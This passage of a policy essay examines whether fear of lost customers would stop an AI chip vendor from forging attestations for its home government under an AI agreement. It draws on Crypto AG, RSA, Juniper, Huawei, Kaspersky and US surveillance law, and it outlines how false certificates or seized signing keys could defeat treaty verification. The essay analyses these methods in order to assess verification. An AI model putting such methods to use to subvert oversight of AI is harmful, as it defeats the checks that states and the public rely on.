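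The company also made profits, which its owners shared. Some accounts put its profit for 1975 at 51 million Swiss francs, or about $20 million at the time. That was more likely its total sales, because a profit that large would have been well over 100,000 francs for each of its roughly 400 employees. By the early 1990s sales were falling and the agencies had to subsidize the company. The CIA kept it anyway, presumably because it valued the messages it could read more than the profits.

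### A neutral country and a good name

Hagelin moved his business from Sweden to Switzerland for lower taxes and looser export rules, but the location later proved ideal for espionage. The Swiss delegation points out that Swiss companies benefit abroad from the country's image of neutrality, which gives foreign intelligence services a reason to use one as cover. A government in Jakarta or Buenos Aires that distrusted both Washington and Moscow could see a Swiss supplier as the safe choice.

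Crypto AG's reputation was a large part of what the CIA and the BND bought. Dobson and colleagues call the existing customer base a key component of the operation's success. The agencies could have built the same machines through a new company, but they would have needed years to persuade anyone to trust the machines.

In the refusal condition, a good reputation increases V, the future profit that a vendor could lose. Crypto AG's history suggests that it also increases B, the reward for helping, an effect missing from the reputation argument. B rises because a government gains most from corrupting a supplier that nobody suspects. A vendor's trustworthy record therefore reassures a rival state less than it would if the home state's offer didn't grow with the vendor's reputation.

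Switzerland behaved much like the other governments that discovered the weakness. According to GPDel, its foreign intelligence service learned in the fall of 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The service began collecting technical details so that it could break the ciphers too, and later did so with American consent. It kept this from its minister, even while the federal police were trying to find out who owned Crypto AG. The police gave up in the mid-1990s without an answer. Swissinfo quotes GPDel member Philippe Bauer calling the eavesdropping a service to Switzerland.

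Swiss authorities also used Crypto AG's equipment, and the delegation believes that they always received secure machines. It says an important reason is that the authorities could inspect the machines and even influence their design, which is possible only when a supplier develops and makes them in Switzerland. The delegation concluded that buying encryption from foreign suppliers would be irresponsible. Swiss authorities therefore did not protect their own secrets by relying on the national reputation that reassured Crypto AG's other customers.

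### Warnings that customers ignored

Customers had many chances to become suspicious. In 1960 two NSA employees defected to the Soviet Union and told a press conference in Moscow that the United States was reading the messages of Italy, Turkey, Indonesia and other countries. In 1969 Friedman left copies of his letters to Hagelin to a library in Virginia. Drawing on these letters, a biographer hinted at the arrangement in 1977, and the journalist James Bamford described it in a book in the early 1980s. The company dismissed Bamford's account as a rumor meant to deprive poorer countries of good Swiss machines. Dover and Aldrich found that such revelations did surprisingly little damage.

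Some employees noticed the weaknesses too. Engineers often questioned the algorithms supplied from outside, and managers said Siemens consultants had designed them. In 1977 Syria complained about weak ciphers, and an engineer traveled to Damascus and fixed them. The Americans and Germans could no longer read Syrian messages, and the chief executive dismissed the engineer. An honest employee can evidently spoil a deception by doing the job properly, even without exposing it.

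Argentina had the clearest warning. In April 1982, at the start of the Falklands War, a British MP said in the House of Commons that Britain had been reading Argentine diplomatic messages. Argentina began changing its keys every hour instead of every three days, which made codebreaking much harder, but it kept buying from Crypto AG until the 1990s.

Some of the famous clues that Crypto AG's machines were compromised are doubtful. After a bomb killed people at a Berlin nightclub in 1986, President Reagan revealed that the United States had read Libyan messages about the attack, and many writers say this nearly exposed the company. Jacobs's sources in Dutch intelligence never saw any Libyan traffic from Crypto AG machines. They also say that the Iranian messages about the murder of a former prime minister in 1991, which are also cited as a clue, were encrypted by clerks by hand. Customers may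 have missed fewer clues than the popular story suggests.

Still, many customers stayed with Crypto AG even though they had good reason to worry. Dover and Aldrich explain that new equipment was expensive and that nobody could promise it would be safer. Many governments also feared a neighbor more than the United States, as Argentina did Chile and Pakistan did India. A cipher that only the Americans could break still met most of their needs.

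The agencies also made it harder to find a better supplier. They supplied NATO members with American and British designs at almost no cost, so that European companies would have little reason to develop their own. They placed undercover officers in or near Gretag, a Swiss competitor, to influence its managers. When that failed, they spread damaging stories about its products. The BND also had agreements with several German manufacturers. A customer who left Crypto AG could easily have chosen another supplier with the same problem.

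### The Bühler affair

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's leading salesmen, during a routine visit to Tehran and held him for nine months on suspicion of espionage. Bühler knew nothing about the operation. The White House forbade the CIA to pay for his release, so the BND arranged the $1 million that Iran demanded, and he came home in January 1993.

The company dismissed Bühler in March, against the wishes of both agencies, which wanted to keep him close and quiet. In November it paid him 250,000 francs in compensation but forgot to require his silence. He told journalists what he and his colleagues suspected. A Swiss reporter published a book about the case in March 1994, television programs followed, and the Baltimore Sun added much new detail in December 1995.

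By 1996 Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had canceled or suspended their contracts. This is the best evidence in the case that a vendor loses business when it is exposed. Bühler, a salesman with a grievance, persuaded customers who had not been convinced by defectors or a bestselling author. But the scandal can't explain the whole decline, because sales were falling before he spoke out. New encryption methods had also given governments more choice, and many were writing their own ciphers. The company kept enough customers to stay open for another two decades.

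The affair had a quicker effect on one of the owners. In 1993 the head of the BND told the CIA that support in the German government was waning, and Germany sold its half for $17 million. The CIA became the sole owner on June 30, 1994, and continued the operation. Dobson attributes Germany's decision mainly to its new position in Europe after reunification, since it was awkward to read Italy's and Greece's messages while planning a common currency and foreign policy with them. German officials also feared further revelations. Fear for a reputation therefore helped end Germany's complicity, but the reputation was the government's rather than the company's, and the fear came 23 years after the purchase.

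Crypto AG, then owned by the CIA, was broken up in 2018, and two new firms took over its assets. The full story came out in 2020, when Crypto AG no longer had customers to lose. The successors bore the penalty when the Swiss government suspended their general export licenses, although their managers said they had known nothing of Crypto AG's past.

The delay would have made even a severe penalty a weak deterrent. If a buyer in 1970 discounted future losses at 10% a year, a dollar of business lost in 1994 would have counted for about ten cents, and a dollar lost in 2020 for less than one cent.

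### Governments that used the weakness instead of exposing it

In 1976 Denmark, Sweden and West Germany began to cooperate on intercepting and decoding foreign messages. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. Jacobs first revealed the alliance, which its members called Maximator, in 2020.

Germany gave its partners the algorithms inside the weakened machines. Each partner had to find its own way to break them, partly because intelligence services don't like to depend on decoded messages that someone else might have made up. The Dutch codebreakers claimed to have read the traffic of almost 75 countries. According to a Dutch source, one of them traveled to Britain after the Falklands War began and explained how the Argentine machines worked. A BND author assumed that the British already had the method from the Americans.

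A BND document lists Denmark, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries that knew how to exploit the machines, though they did not necessarily know who owned the company. None of these governments warned the customers, some of which were their allies. This suggests that allied governments might not punish a chip vendor for helping Washington.

The Soviet Union also seems to have read messages from the machines and kept quiet about it. Dover and Aldrich cite East German archives and a defector from the KGB's codebreaking department as evidence. In the 1980s, Moscow followed the crisis in Lebanon partly through the Greek ambassador's reports to Athens. It could have embarrassed the United States by publishing what it knew, as it had done with the defectors in 1960, but it apparently preferred to keep reading the messages.

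The comparison with a treaty is imperfect, because the Soviet Union was not one of the victims. A government that discovered it had been deceived by a false attestation would have more to complain about, and no stream of other countries' messages to protect. But if the weakness was in every chip, the government would face much the same choice as Moscow did.

### How far the case applies to a listed chip company

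Defenders of the reputation argument can fairly object that Crypto AG differed from the companies they have in mind. After 1970 the agencies that wanted to cheat owned the company, so nobody had to choose between a government's wishes and the shareholders' money. The company was also tiny. Nvidia now takes in as much revenue in under three hours as Crypto AG did in all of 1975, adjusted for inflation. The CIA couldn't secretly buy a company that publishes its accounts and has millions of shareholders. Crypto AG's history therefore does not weaken the premise that a global vendor has much to lose.

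Some companies cooperated when the agencies didn't own them, which does weaken the premise that managers would weigh this loss above a government's rewards and threats. Crypto AG itself cooperated for almost twenty years under Hagelin before the agencies bought it. Philips is a closer match for a modern vendor because it was a multinational with a famous brand and a huge range of products. When the CIA and the BND couldn't agree on whether to sell weak machines to Turkey, a NATO ally, the Americans approached Philips through the Dutch authority for secure communications. Philips built a special weakened model for Turkey, as one of its former cryptographers has publicly confirmed. In a separate deal, the NSA paid Philips tens of millions of dollars to take over a pocket device with strong encryption and sell it with an algorithm that the NSA supplied.

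These examples show that a large independent company may agree to help, but not how often companies do. Companies that refused have little reason to publicize it, and the historians worked from the records of an operation that succeeded. Gretag seems to have resisted the agencies' approaches for a time, and they responded by trying to ruin its products' reputation.

The case offers little evidence on whether a vendor is free to refuse. The agencies used friendship, money, threats and ownership, and nothing suggests they ever needed a court order. Gretag's treatment does show that a vendor can suffer for refusing even when refusal is legal.

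This case weakens the premise that complicity would probably come to light. Employees, customers and at least one author identified the problem, but conclusive proof took half a century to emerge, and it came from histories that the agencies had written to celebrate their success. Chips are easier to investigate in one respect, because any researcher can buy one, while cipher machines were sold mostly to governments. But Crypto AG had to keep thousands of machines weak through decades of complaints and repairs, which is much harder than hiding one false attestation.

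The case also weakens the premise that customers would leave, at least while they have only suspicions. Crypto AG's machines were useful only for keeping messages secret, so a customer who believed the rumors had no reason to own one. A company that uses AI chips only to train models in its own building would have less reason to leave, because it would lose very little by staying.

The Soviet Union and China, the states most like the rival in an AI agreement, never bought Crypto AG's machines, because both distrusted the company's origins, and they had their own codemakers. The governments that trusted its reputation needed a supplier and did not see themselves as the main target. Western governments have since been similarly wary of Chinese network equipment. GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, compares worries about Huawei with the Crypto AG affair and notes that states have used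 companies as proxies for decades.

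## What customers did after past exposures

Most of Crypto AG's customers stayed while they had heard only rumors, but two intelligence services owned the company. Independent commercial firms are a better guide to how customers would treat a chip vendor caught helping its government. Economists have measured how much such firms lose when other kinds of misconduct become public, and a few security companies have faced situations closer to the chip vendor's.

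### What misconduct costs a listed company

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that American regulators and prosecutors pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, a company lost 38% of its stock market value when the news broke. To isolate the reputational loss, Karpoff and colleagues subtracted the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the share price, as well as the fines and lawsuits that investors could expect. They attributed the rest, about two thirds of the loss, to customers, suppliers and lenders dealing with the company on worse terms.

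Lost reputation cost the average company about a quarter of its value, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. The loss was larger for companies that depend on unwritten promises to the people they deal with, as Klein and Leffler's model of reputation predicts.

The method counts any otherwise unexplained loss as reputational. Some of that loss comes from higher borrowing costs, which would matter little to a vendor as profitable as Nvidia. The victims in these cases were also investors, who set the share price.

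The reputational penalty seems to disappear when the victim does no business with the company. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined British financial firms, where the effect is easier to measure because the regulator makes a single announcement that includes the fine. Firms that had harmed customers or investors suffered reputational losses nearly nine times their fines, while those that had harmed third parties suffered none. In a 2011 version of the study, the latter group's share prices rose slightly, if at all.

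Pollution follows the same pattern. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluting companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves no loss to attribute to damaged reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) found the same with newer cases.

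The evidence on bribery is more mixed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin, in *Foreign Bribery*, examined all 143 American enforcement actions brought from 1978 to May 2013 against listed companies for bribing foreign officials. Companies that faced only bribery charges lost 2.6% of their value on average, with no significant damage to their reputation. Those also charged with financial fraud lost 33.1%. Most companies in the first group gained at least as much from the business they won with bribes as they lost by getting caught. By contrast, *Corporate Reputation's Invisible Hand* attributes 82% of the share value lost in bribery cases to reputation. The studies may differ in how they treat cases that also involve fraud, since Karpoff and colleagues found most of the damage there.

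### Is a deceived foreign state a customer or a bystander?

Foreign bribery is probably the closest of these offenses to helping a government cheat on a treaty. In both cases, the company profits from wrongdoing abroad that doesn't harm its ordinary customers. A rival state relies on the vendor's certificates but may buy very little from it, so a retailer that uses the same chips would see the state as a third party. If customers reacted as they do to foreign bribery, the vendor would lose almost nothing.

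But a bribe doesn't make the briber's product worse, whereas a false attestation is a defect in the product itself. A bank that rents a secure enclave in somebody else's data center relies on the same root of trust as the rival state did. Much like an investor reading a company's accounts, the bank depends on a signed statement it can't check, so the accounting cases are the better comparison for customers like this.

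The vendor's loss would then depend on how many of its customers rely on attestation. If those customers account for 20% of its business, a quarter of that business disappears, and nobody else reacts, the vendor loses 5% of its business. That is half the loss in the weak-deterrence case of the refusal condition. These numbers are illustrative, but most of the vendor's customers would have to rely on attestation before the loss came near the 25% seen in the accounting cases.

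The law can punish a company when reputational damage doesn't. Armour, Mayer and Polo therefore argue in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger fines for harm to third parties. This remedy fails if the company's home state ordered the harm.

### RSA and the ten-million-dollar default

RSA was one of the best-known names in encryption, and other companies built its BSafe toolkit into their products. *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, December 2013) reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC, the random number generator with the suspected NSA backdoor, the toolkit's default. That was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division had earned the previous year.

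RSA had helped defeat the government's Clipper chip in the 1990s. Its customers could reasonably have taken that public fight as evidence of independence, but the contract was secret.

RSA worded its denials carefully. Princeton CITP, a university technology policy center, quotes it denying a secret contract to adopt a "known flawed" generator, and Dice's *RSA Chief Ducks Controversy Talks Net Peace* (2014) quotes it denying any contract made "with the intention of weakening RSA's products". RSA did not deny in either statement that the NSA had paid it. According to Schneier on Security's *NSA Spying*, RSA explained that it chose Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA still had "a trusted role" in developing encryption standards. Most of the current and former employees Menn interviewed thought RSA had been wrong to sign, but several agreed that officials had misled it. If they did, RSA weakened its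 products unknowingly.

On the day of the report, the technology commentator Gruber (2013) wrote that if it was true, RSA "might as well just shut their doors", because nobody would trust the company again. At least nine speakers withdrew from its annual conference, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). One of the first was the Finnish researcher Mikko Hypponen, who didn't expect RSA to suffer. He pointed out that most of the speakers were American and asked why they would care about surveillance of foreigners, according to eWeek's *RSA Show Boycott Spreads in Wake of NSA Allegations*. Some Americans did withdraw, but he was right about the company. The conference drew a record of more than 28,500 people, according to SecurityWeek (2014), and a visitor from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, saw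 about 30 seconds of protest all week.

The accounts of EMC, which owned RSA by then, show no sign of customers leaving in large numbers either. RSA's revenue was $889 million in 2012, $987 million in 2013 and $1,035 million in 2014, the first full year after the report. Growth slowed from 11% to 5%. If the scandal caused all of this slowdown, it cost RSA about $60 million in 2014, or 6% of its revenue. EMC's share price is a poor measure of the scandal's effect, because RSA brought in only 4% of EMC's sales.

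The first reports about Dual EC came out in September 2013, and RSA told its customers to stop using it. RSA's growth still accelerated to 17% in the last quarter of that year, as its parent company, EMC, reported in January 2014. Many customers bought other products, such as the tokens that generate login codes, and had no need to leave over a flaw in the BSafe toolkit. Those who did use BSafe could switch to another generator and keep the rest of the toolkit.

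RSA's shareholders had also changed. RSA was an independent listed company when it adopted Dual EC, and EMC bought it in 2006 for about $2.1 billion. The investors who benefited from the NSA's money had therefore sold their shares seven years before the public learned the secret, at a price that didn't reflect it. The risk to a company's reputation deters its owners from cheating only if they expect to still own the company when the cheating is exposed, or if a buyer can discover it and pay less.

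### Juniper's altered constant

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced in December 2015 that it had found "unauthorised code" in its firewalls. The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021) says the breach may have exposed telephone companies and American military agencies to years of spying.

Juniper's firewalls also used Dual EC. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2016) found that an intruder had replaced one of the algorithm's constants, which allowed the intruder to read customers' encrypted traffic. Dual EC's design already allowed for a backdoor, and the new constant changed who could use it.

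Juniper's customers learned of the break-in long before they learned how the backdoor had reportedly got into its products. In 2021 Bloomberg, citing former employees and an official, reported that Juniper had included the Dual EC algorithm because the Pentagon insisted on it and tied some future contracts to it. Some engineers were worried, but the company wanted to satisfy a large customer. Bloomberg also reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had hijacked the algorithm in 2012. According to CyberScoop, the US government has never publicly assessed who was responsible.

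Juniper looked like an honest victim in 2015. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) reports the cryptographer Matt Blaze's view that the company deserved credit for admitting there was a backdoor instead of quietly fixing it.

Juniper's sales had been growing fast, with a 20% rise in the last quarter of 2015, only two weeks of which came after the announcement (Juniper Networks, *Company Delivers Strong Year-Over-Year and Sequential Revenue and Earnings Growth*, 2016). In the next quarter, total revenue was up 3% on the year before, but product sales were down 1.5% (Juniper Networks, 2016). Revenue for all of 2016 grew by about 3%.

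Juniper's security products did much worse than the company as a whole. Their sales fell by roughly a quarter in 2016, although they had been declining for years as customers abandoned the older models. Some of that fall may well have been a penalty for the bad code. If so, the penalty left the routers and switches, which made up most of Juniper's business, almost untouched. This case gives little support to Klein and Leffler's argument that a firm with many products puts all of them at risk by cheating on one.

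### Cisco and the cloud after Snowden

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described American surveillance on a scale that surprised many allies, and some of it went through American companies. Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment, was among the first to report trouble. In November 2013 it said quarterly orders had fallen by 25% in Brazil, 30% in Russia and 18% in China. Executives said the disclosures had made some customers hesitate, especially in China, but did not blame them for the whole drop. Cisco's shares fell about 11% in a day.

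In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a photograph of NSA staff opening a Cisco box in transit to install spying equipment. Nothing suggested that Cisco knew. Its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama that the company could not operate in this way, and Cisco later offered to ship equipment to unrelated addresses to make it harder for spies to identify a particular customer's order.

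Cisco's revenue fell from $48.6 billion in the year to July 2013 to $47.1 billion the following year, then recovered to $49.2 billion. The share price was back above its earlier level within a year of the November fall. China was the exception. According to Reuters, Beijing's central purchasing list for government offices had 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. Beijing also dropped other foreign brands from the list in favor of Chinese ones, and Huawei made equipment that could replace Cisco's.

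Forecasters expected far worse for cloud computing. In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, estimated that American providers would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. The higher figure assumed they would lose a fifth of their foreign market. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016. These forecasts had some support from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had already canceled a project with an American provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one.

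Amazon's cloud revenue instead grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. That doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, since it might have grown faster without the leaks. Market shares are a better test, because customers who left would have moved to other providers. In Europe, where the anger was loudest, local providers' share of the market fell from a little over a quarter in 2017 to about 15% in 2022. American companies did lose some business. In 2014, for example, the German government decided to end a network contract with Verizon. But most customers who said in a survey that they distrusted American providers kept buying from them, because the American services were cheaper and did more.

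### Huawei and Kaspersky

Two companies on the other side lost much more, with less evidence against them. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, has faced suspicion in the United States since at least 2012, when the House intelligence committee advised American carriers not to buy from it. No government has published proof that Huawei planted a backdoor for Beijing. A British center set up to examine Huawei's products reported serious and persistent flaws, but British officials attributed them to poor engineering and said they did not believe the Chinese state was responsible.

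Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018 because it judged that some suppliers were likely to be subject to a foreign government's orders, which made their past conduct largely irrelevant. In July 2020 Britain told its carriers to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027, after new American export rules had cut off the company's supply of chips. The carriers had asked for more time because they expected the work to be expensive. In the United States, regulators put the cost of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, much of it in small rural networks, at nearly $5 billion. Many of these customers would have stayed with their suppliers if governments had not intervened.

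Huawei's total revenue fell by 29% in 2021, mostly because the United States had stopped it from buying advanced chips for its phones and because it had sold its cheaper phone brand. The drop therefore greatly overstates how much revenue Huawei lost from distrust alone.

Customers of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, could remove its products in minutes. In September 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove them. The next month newspapers reported that Russian state hackers had used the software to find secret files on an NSA worker's home computer. Kaspersky replied that its program had picked up the files while looking for viruses, as it was designed to, and that the company had deleted them. It then moved much of its customers' data to Switzerland and invited outsiders to inspect its source code.

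None of this saved Kaspersky's American business. North American sales fell by 8% in 2017 and by 25% in 2018, and retailers such as Best Buy stopped selling the software though no law required them to. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned new sales, mainly because Russia had power over the company, and Kaspersky left the United States. But customers elsewhere could still choose the software, and enough of them did that worldwide revenue grew in both 2017 and 2018 and reached a record of about $820 million in 2024.

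### Why some companies lost more than others

| Company | What the public learned | What happened to sales | Did a government order customers to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | The NSA reportedly paid for a weak default | Growth slowed from 11% to 5% | No |
| Juniper | An intruder had altered its code | Total up 3%, security products down about a quarter | No |
| Cisco | The NSA had tampered with shipments | Down 3%, then recovered | In China, for official purchases |
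| Huawei | No proof, but Chinese law binds it | Lost 5G markets in several countries | Yes |
| Kaspersky | Disputed reports of help to Russian hackers | North American sales fell by 25% in 2018 and ended in 2024 | Yes |

Five companies are too few for statistics, but whether a government banned the company's products separates the heavy losses from the light ones better than any other factor. A ban also removes the competitive disadvantage a carrier would face if it dropped Huawei on its own, because its competitors have to pay too.

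Proof of intent explains surprisingly little of the difference in the five companies' losses. None of them faced public proof that it had knowingly helped a government spy on its customers, and the evidence against the two with the largest losses was no better than the evidence against RSA. We therefore can't infer from these cases how customers would treat a vendor whose own emails showed that it had forged an attestation. Customers would probably be harsher on that vendor, as investors were on the companies that falsified their accounts.

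A customer who accepts that a vendor had no choice but to obey its government should also expect it to obey next time, so this excuse may protect the managers' reputations without saving any sales. A writer at CERIAS made the excuse for RSA, noting that companies face legal pressures "that are not easily dismissed". But the main charge against Huawei and Kaspersky was that their governments could compel them to help.

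Customers' responses also depended on how easily they could switch suppliers. Kaspersky's American customers had a dozen other antivirus programs available, and Chinese offices could buy from Huawei instead of Cisco. The Pentagon often has no other supplier. *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) found that reports of fraud hurt military suppliers' share prices, but significantly less for the 100 largest contractors, even after allowing for company size. In those cases the suppliers had cheated the customer itself, and it still had to keep buying.

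### What this means for a chip vendor

An AI chip vendor is more like a large military contractor than like Kaspersky, because few companies make comparable chips and customers who switch also have to rewrite software and retrain engineers. The customers with the best alternatives are the big cloud companies that design their own chips, and most of them are in the vendor's home country.

The RSA and Juniper cases also show that customers can punish a vendor without leaving it, by no longer relying on the feature that failed. A bank that no longer trusted Nvidia's attestation could move its most sensitive work to machines in its own building that still use Nvidia chips, and Nvidia would keep the revenue.

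Only governments could make the loss large, and it isn't clear which ones would act. The United States led the campaign against Huawei, and it had many allies, a huge market and control over the chips that Huawei needed. If Nvidia deceived Beijing for Washington, China would have to lead a similar campaign, and it can't offer other countries a comparable supply of advanced chips. A European government might bar American enclaves from its ministries, as Germany did with Verizon's network, but banning purchases of American AI chips altogether would badly hurt its own companies.

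On this evidence, the vendor seems more likely to lose 5% to 10% of its business than the 50% assumed in the strong-deterrence case, at least for the first few years. The loss could be larger if Chinese chips improved or if the scandal included documentary evidence. In the weak case, a loss of 5% instead of 10% would halve an expected cost that was already too small to matter.

### Punishing a vendor that has done nothing

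The threat of losing a market gives a vendor a reason to refuse to help its government cheat only if refusing would let it keep that market. Huawei and Kaspersky show that distrust can shut a company out of whole countries, but they support the reputation argument only if the companies could have kept those markets by behaving well.

An honest vendor might lose the same business on suspicion, so the refusal condition needs a small change. Until now, p was the chance of exposure if the vendor helps, which assumes that an honest vendor is safe. It should instead be the amount by which helping raises the chance of losing the business. The table applies this change to the strong-deterrence case, with illustrative chances.

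| Chance of the loss if it helps | Chance of the loss if it stays honest | Expected loss caused by helping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | $207 billion |
| 50% | 40% | $41 billion |
| 50% | 48% | $8 billion |

If the government's rewards and threats are worth $10 billion to the vendor, the vendor refuses to help in the first two rows and helps in the last, even though the chance of disaster is 50% in all three.

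Kaspersky spent money opening its source code and moving its data to prove its innocence, but the United States banned it anyway, since no inspection could change which country's law the company was under. Another Russian or Chinese firm could conclude that honesty would earn it little in the American market. It would still have sales in other countries to protect, so suspicion in one country weakens the incentive to be honest but doesn't remove it.

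Once a government excludes a supplier on suspicion, it can no longer threaten it with exclusion, as happened when China excluded Nvidia after the H20 dispute. Governments may still be right to do this, because a telephone network is hard to repair after a war has started.

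## When the law leaves a vendor no choice

Governments excluded Huawei and Kaspersky mainly because of the laws those companies must obey. American and British companies must obey similar laws. If refusing its home state would ruin a vendor, its fear of losing customers may never affect the outcome. This casts doubt on the fourth premise of the reputation argument, that the vendor is free to refuse, and the fifth, that its managers would care more about lost business than about anything the state offers or threatens.

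A government can press a vendor with a legal order, which a court will enforce. It can use its discretion to grant or withhold something the vendor wants, such as a contract or, in Nvidia's case, an export license. Or it can just ask, and the managers may agree because they are patriotic or see no harm in it. In the refusal condition, legal orders and discretion both increase what the vendor loses by refusing. Refusing a friendly request may bring no penalty, though the managers may suspect that it will.

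### What American surveillance law allows

The best-known American power of this kind is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Each year a special court approved the program's general rules, and the government could then send directives to communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The targets had to be foreigners abroad. A company that received a directive had to supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition" and keep the surveillance secret.

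In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a service provider to cover almost any provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. Critics argued that the new definition could dramatically expand surveillance, CyberScoop reported. The Justice Department promised to apply it to only one type of company, which newspapers identified as data centers.

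A sunset clause repealed Section 702 on June 12, 2026, but existing directives remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court can still hold a company in contempt for ignoring a directive, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, and that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. One bill the Congressional Research Service lists would narrow the definition of a provider again.

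If Congress does nothing, the government will need an individual court order for each target. It will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which is easy when the target is a rival government. An individual order can also require help from any "specified person", a broader category than service providers.

Section 702 probably did not cover a company that only designs and sells chips, even after 2024, because such a company has no access to the chips after delivery. But Nvidia also rents out computing power and runs an online service that checks attestation reports, so it is a service provider for at least part of its business.

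The orders a home state could give a vendor would depend on how it wanted to cheat. Suppose the United States is State A and wants to read State B's secret test questions. B's testers are foreigners abroad sending messages to a computer in America, and Section 702 was written to collect messages much like these. The messages travel through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, so the government might need the vendor to certify a key that no genuine enclave holds. A government lawyer could describe that false certificate as assistance in acquiring the messages. If the United States instead wanted to show B a tamer model than the real one, it wouldn't be collecting anyone's messages, so surveillance law offers no obvious basis for ordering a vendor to help.

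### Could a court order a false signature?

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" for carrying out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialed. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy a burden the order placed on it, and whether investigators could have managed without its help.

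In February 2016 a judge used the Act to order Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone owned by the employer of one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted to try every passcode, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, so the FBI asked Apple for a version of the operating system without that limit. The phone would run the new software only if Apple signed it with its private key.

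Apple argued that Congress had never given courts this power, and that a company which had only made and sold the phone was too far removed from the case. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and warned that the software would endanger its other customers. It also argued under the First Amendment that, because American courts have treated computer code as speech, an order to write and sign code would force it to express something it disagreed with. The government replied that the order concerned what the software did, not any opinion, and that nobody would mistake the software for Apple's own view.

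No court resolved the dispute, because the FBI found another way into the phone and withdrew its request in March. A few weeks earlier, a different judge had refused to issue a similar order in a Brooklyn drug case, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Apple's practical objections would be much weaker coming from a chip vendor told to sign a false certificate. Signing takes seconds and requires no new product, and the vendor could hardly claim to be uninvolved when the rival state is relying on its word.

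A chip vendor would have a stronger free-speech objection than Apple had. Apple's signature would have correctly identified the software as Apple's, while a false certificate would be a lie to somebody who relied on it. American courts often let the government forbid a company to talk about surveillance, but they are much more reluctant to force anyone to speak. Lawyers who advise on secrecy orders generally doubt that a court could make a company lie. No published ruling has settled the question, and a secret court might disagree with them.

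The government could avoid the question by demanding the vendor's signing key instead of its signature. During the San Bernardino case, prosecutors pointed out that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key if it wanted to spare its engineers the work. They cited the case of Lavabit, a small encrypted email company in Texas.

In the summer of 2013, investigators seeking to monitor one user of the email service Lavabit, almost certainly Edward Snowden, obtained court orders for the company's private encryption keys. The keys would have exposed the traffic of all its roughly 400,000 users. The owner, Ladar Levison, offered to extract the one user's data himself, then supplied the keys as an 11-page printout in tiny type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He gave in after two days and immediately closed the company. An appeals court upheld the contempt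 finding in 2014 but didn't decide whether the government had been entitled to the keys, because Levison had not properly raised his objections in the lower court.

If officials had a chip vendor's certifying key, they could sign false certificates themselves, and nobody at the company would have to lie. Vendors usually keep such keys in devices designed never to release them, so a court might have to order access to the device rather than the key. The vendor would still be complicit if it knew how officials would use the key. But its managers could tell themselves that they had only obeyed a judge, which is easier than signing a false statement.

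### Production orders and secrecy orders

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. It clearly applies to chip designers and protects companies from claims for damages when they comply. But it seems a poor tool for compelling deception, because its regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't normally supply.

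But officials may read the Act more broadly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned the AI company Anthropic in February 2026 that he might use the Act to make it supply its models without its usual restrictions. He chose a different punishment, so no court has considered whether the Act would have allowed this.

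Secrecy orders only require a vendor to keep quiet, but they make every other kind of order harder to discover. A company may publish the number of surveillance orders it receives only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. An employee who reveals a classified request can go to prison. Securities law also lets the government exempt a company in writing from the duty to keep accurate accounts, if the company is cooperating on a matter of national security. In 2006, President Bush gave the director of national intelligence the power to issue these exemptions. An exemption could let a company keep a secret payment out of its books, though it doesn't allow the company to lie to investors.

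| Instrument | What the government can demand | Does it reach a chip designer? | Could it compel a false attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive (until March 2027) | Help in collecting foreigners' messages | Probably only its online services | Arguably, to intercept messages |
| Individual FISA order | Help in monitoring one foreign power or agent | Yes | Arguably, to intercept messages |
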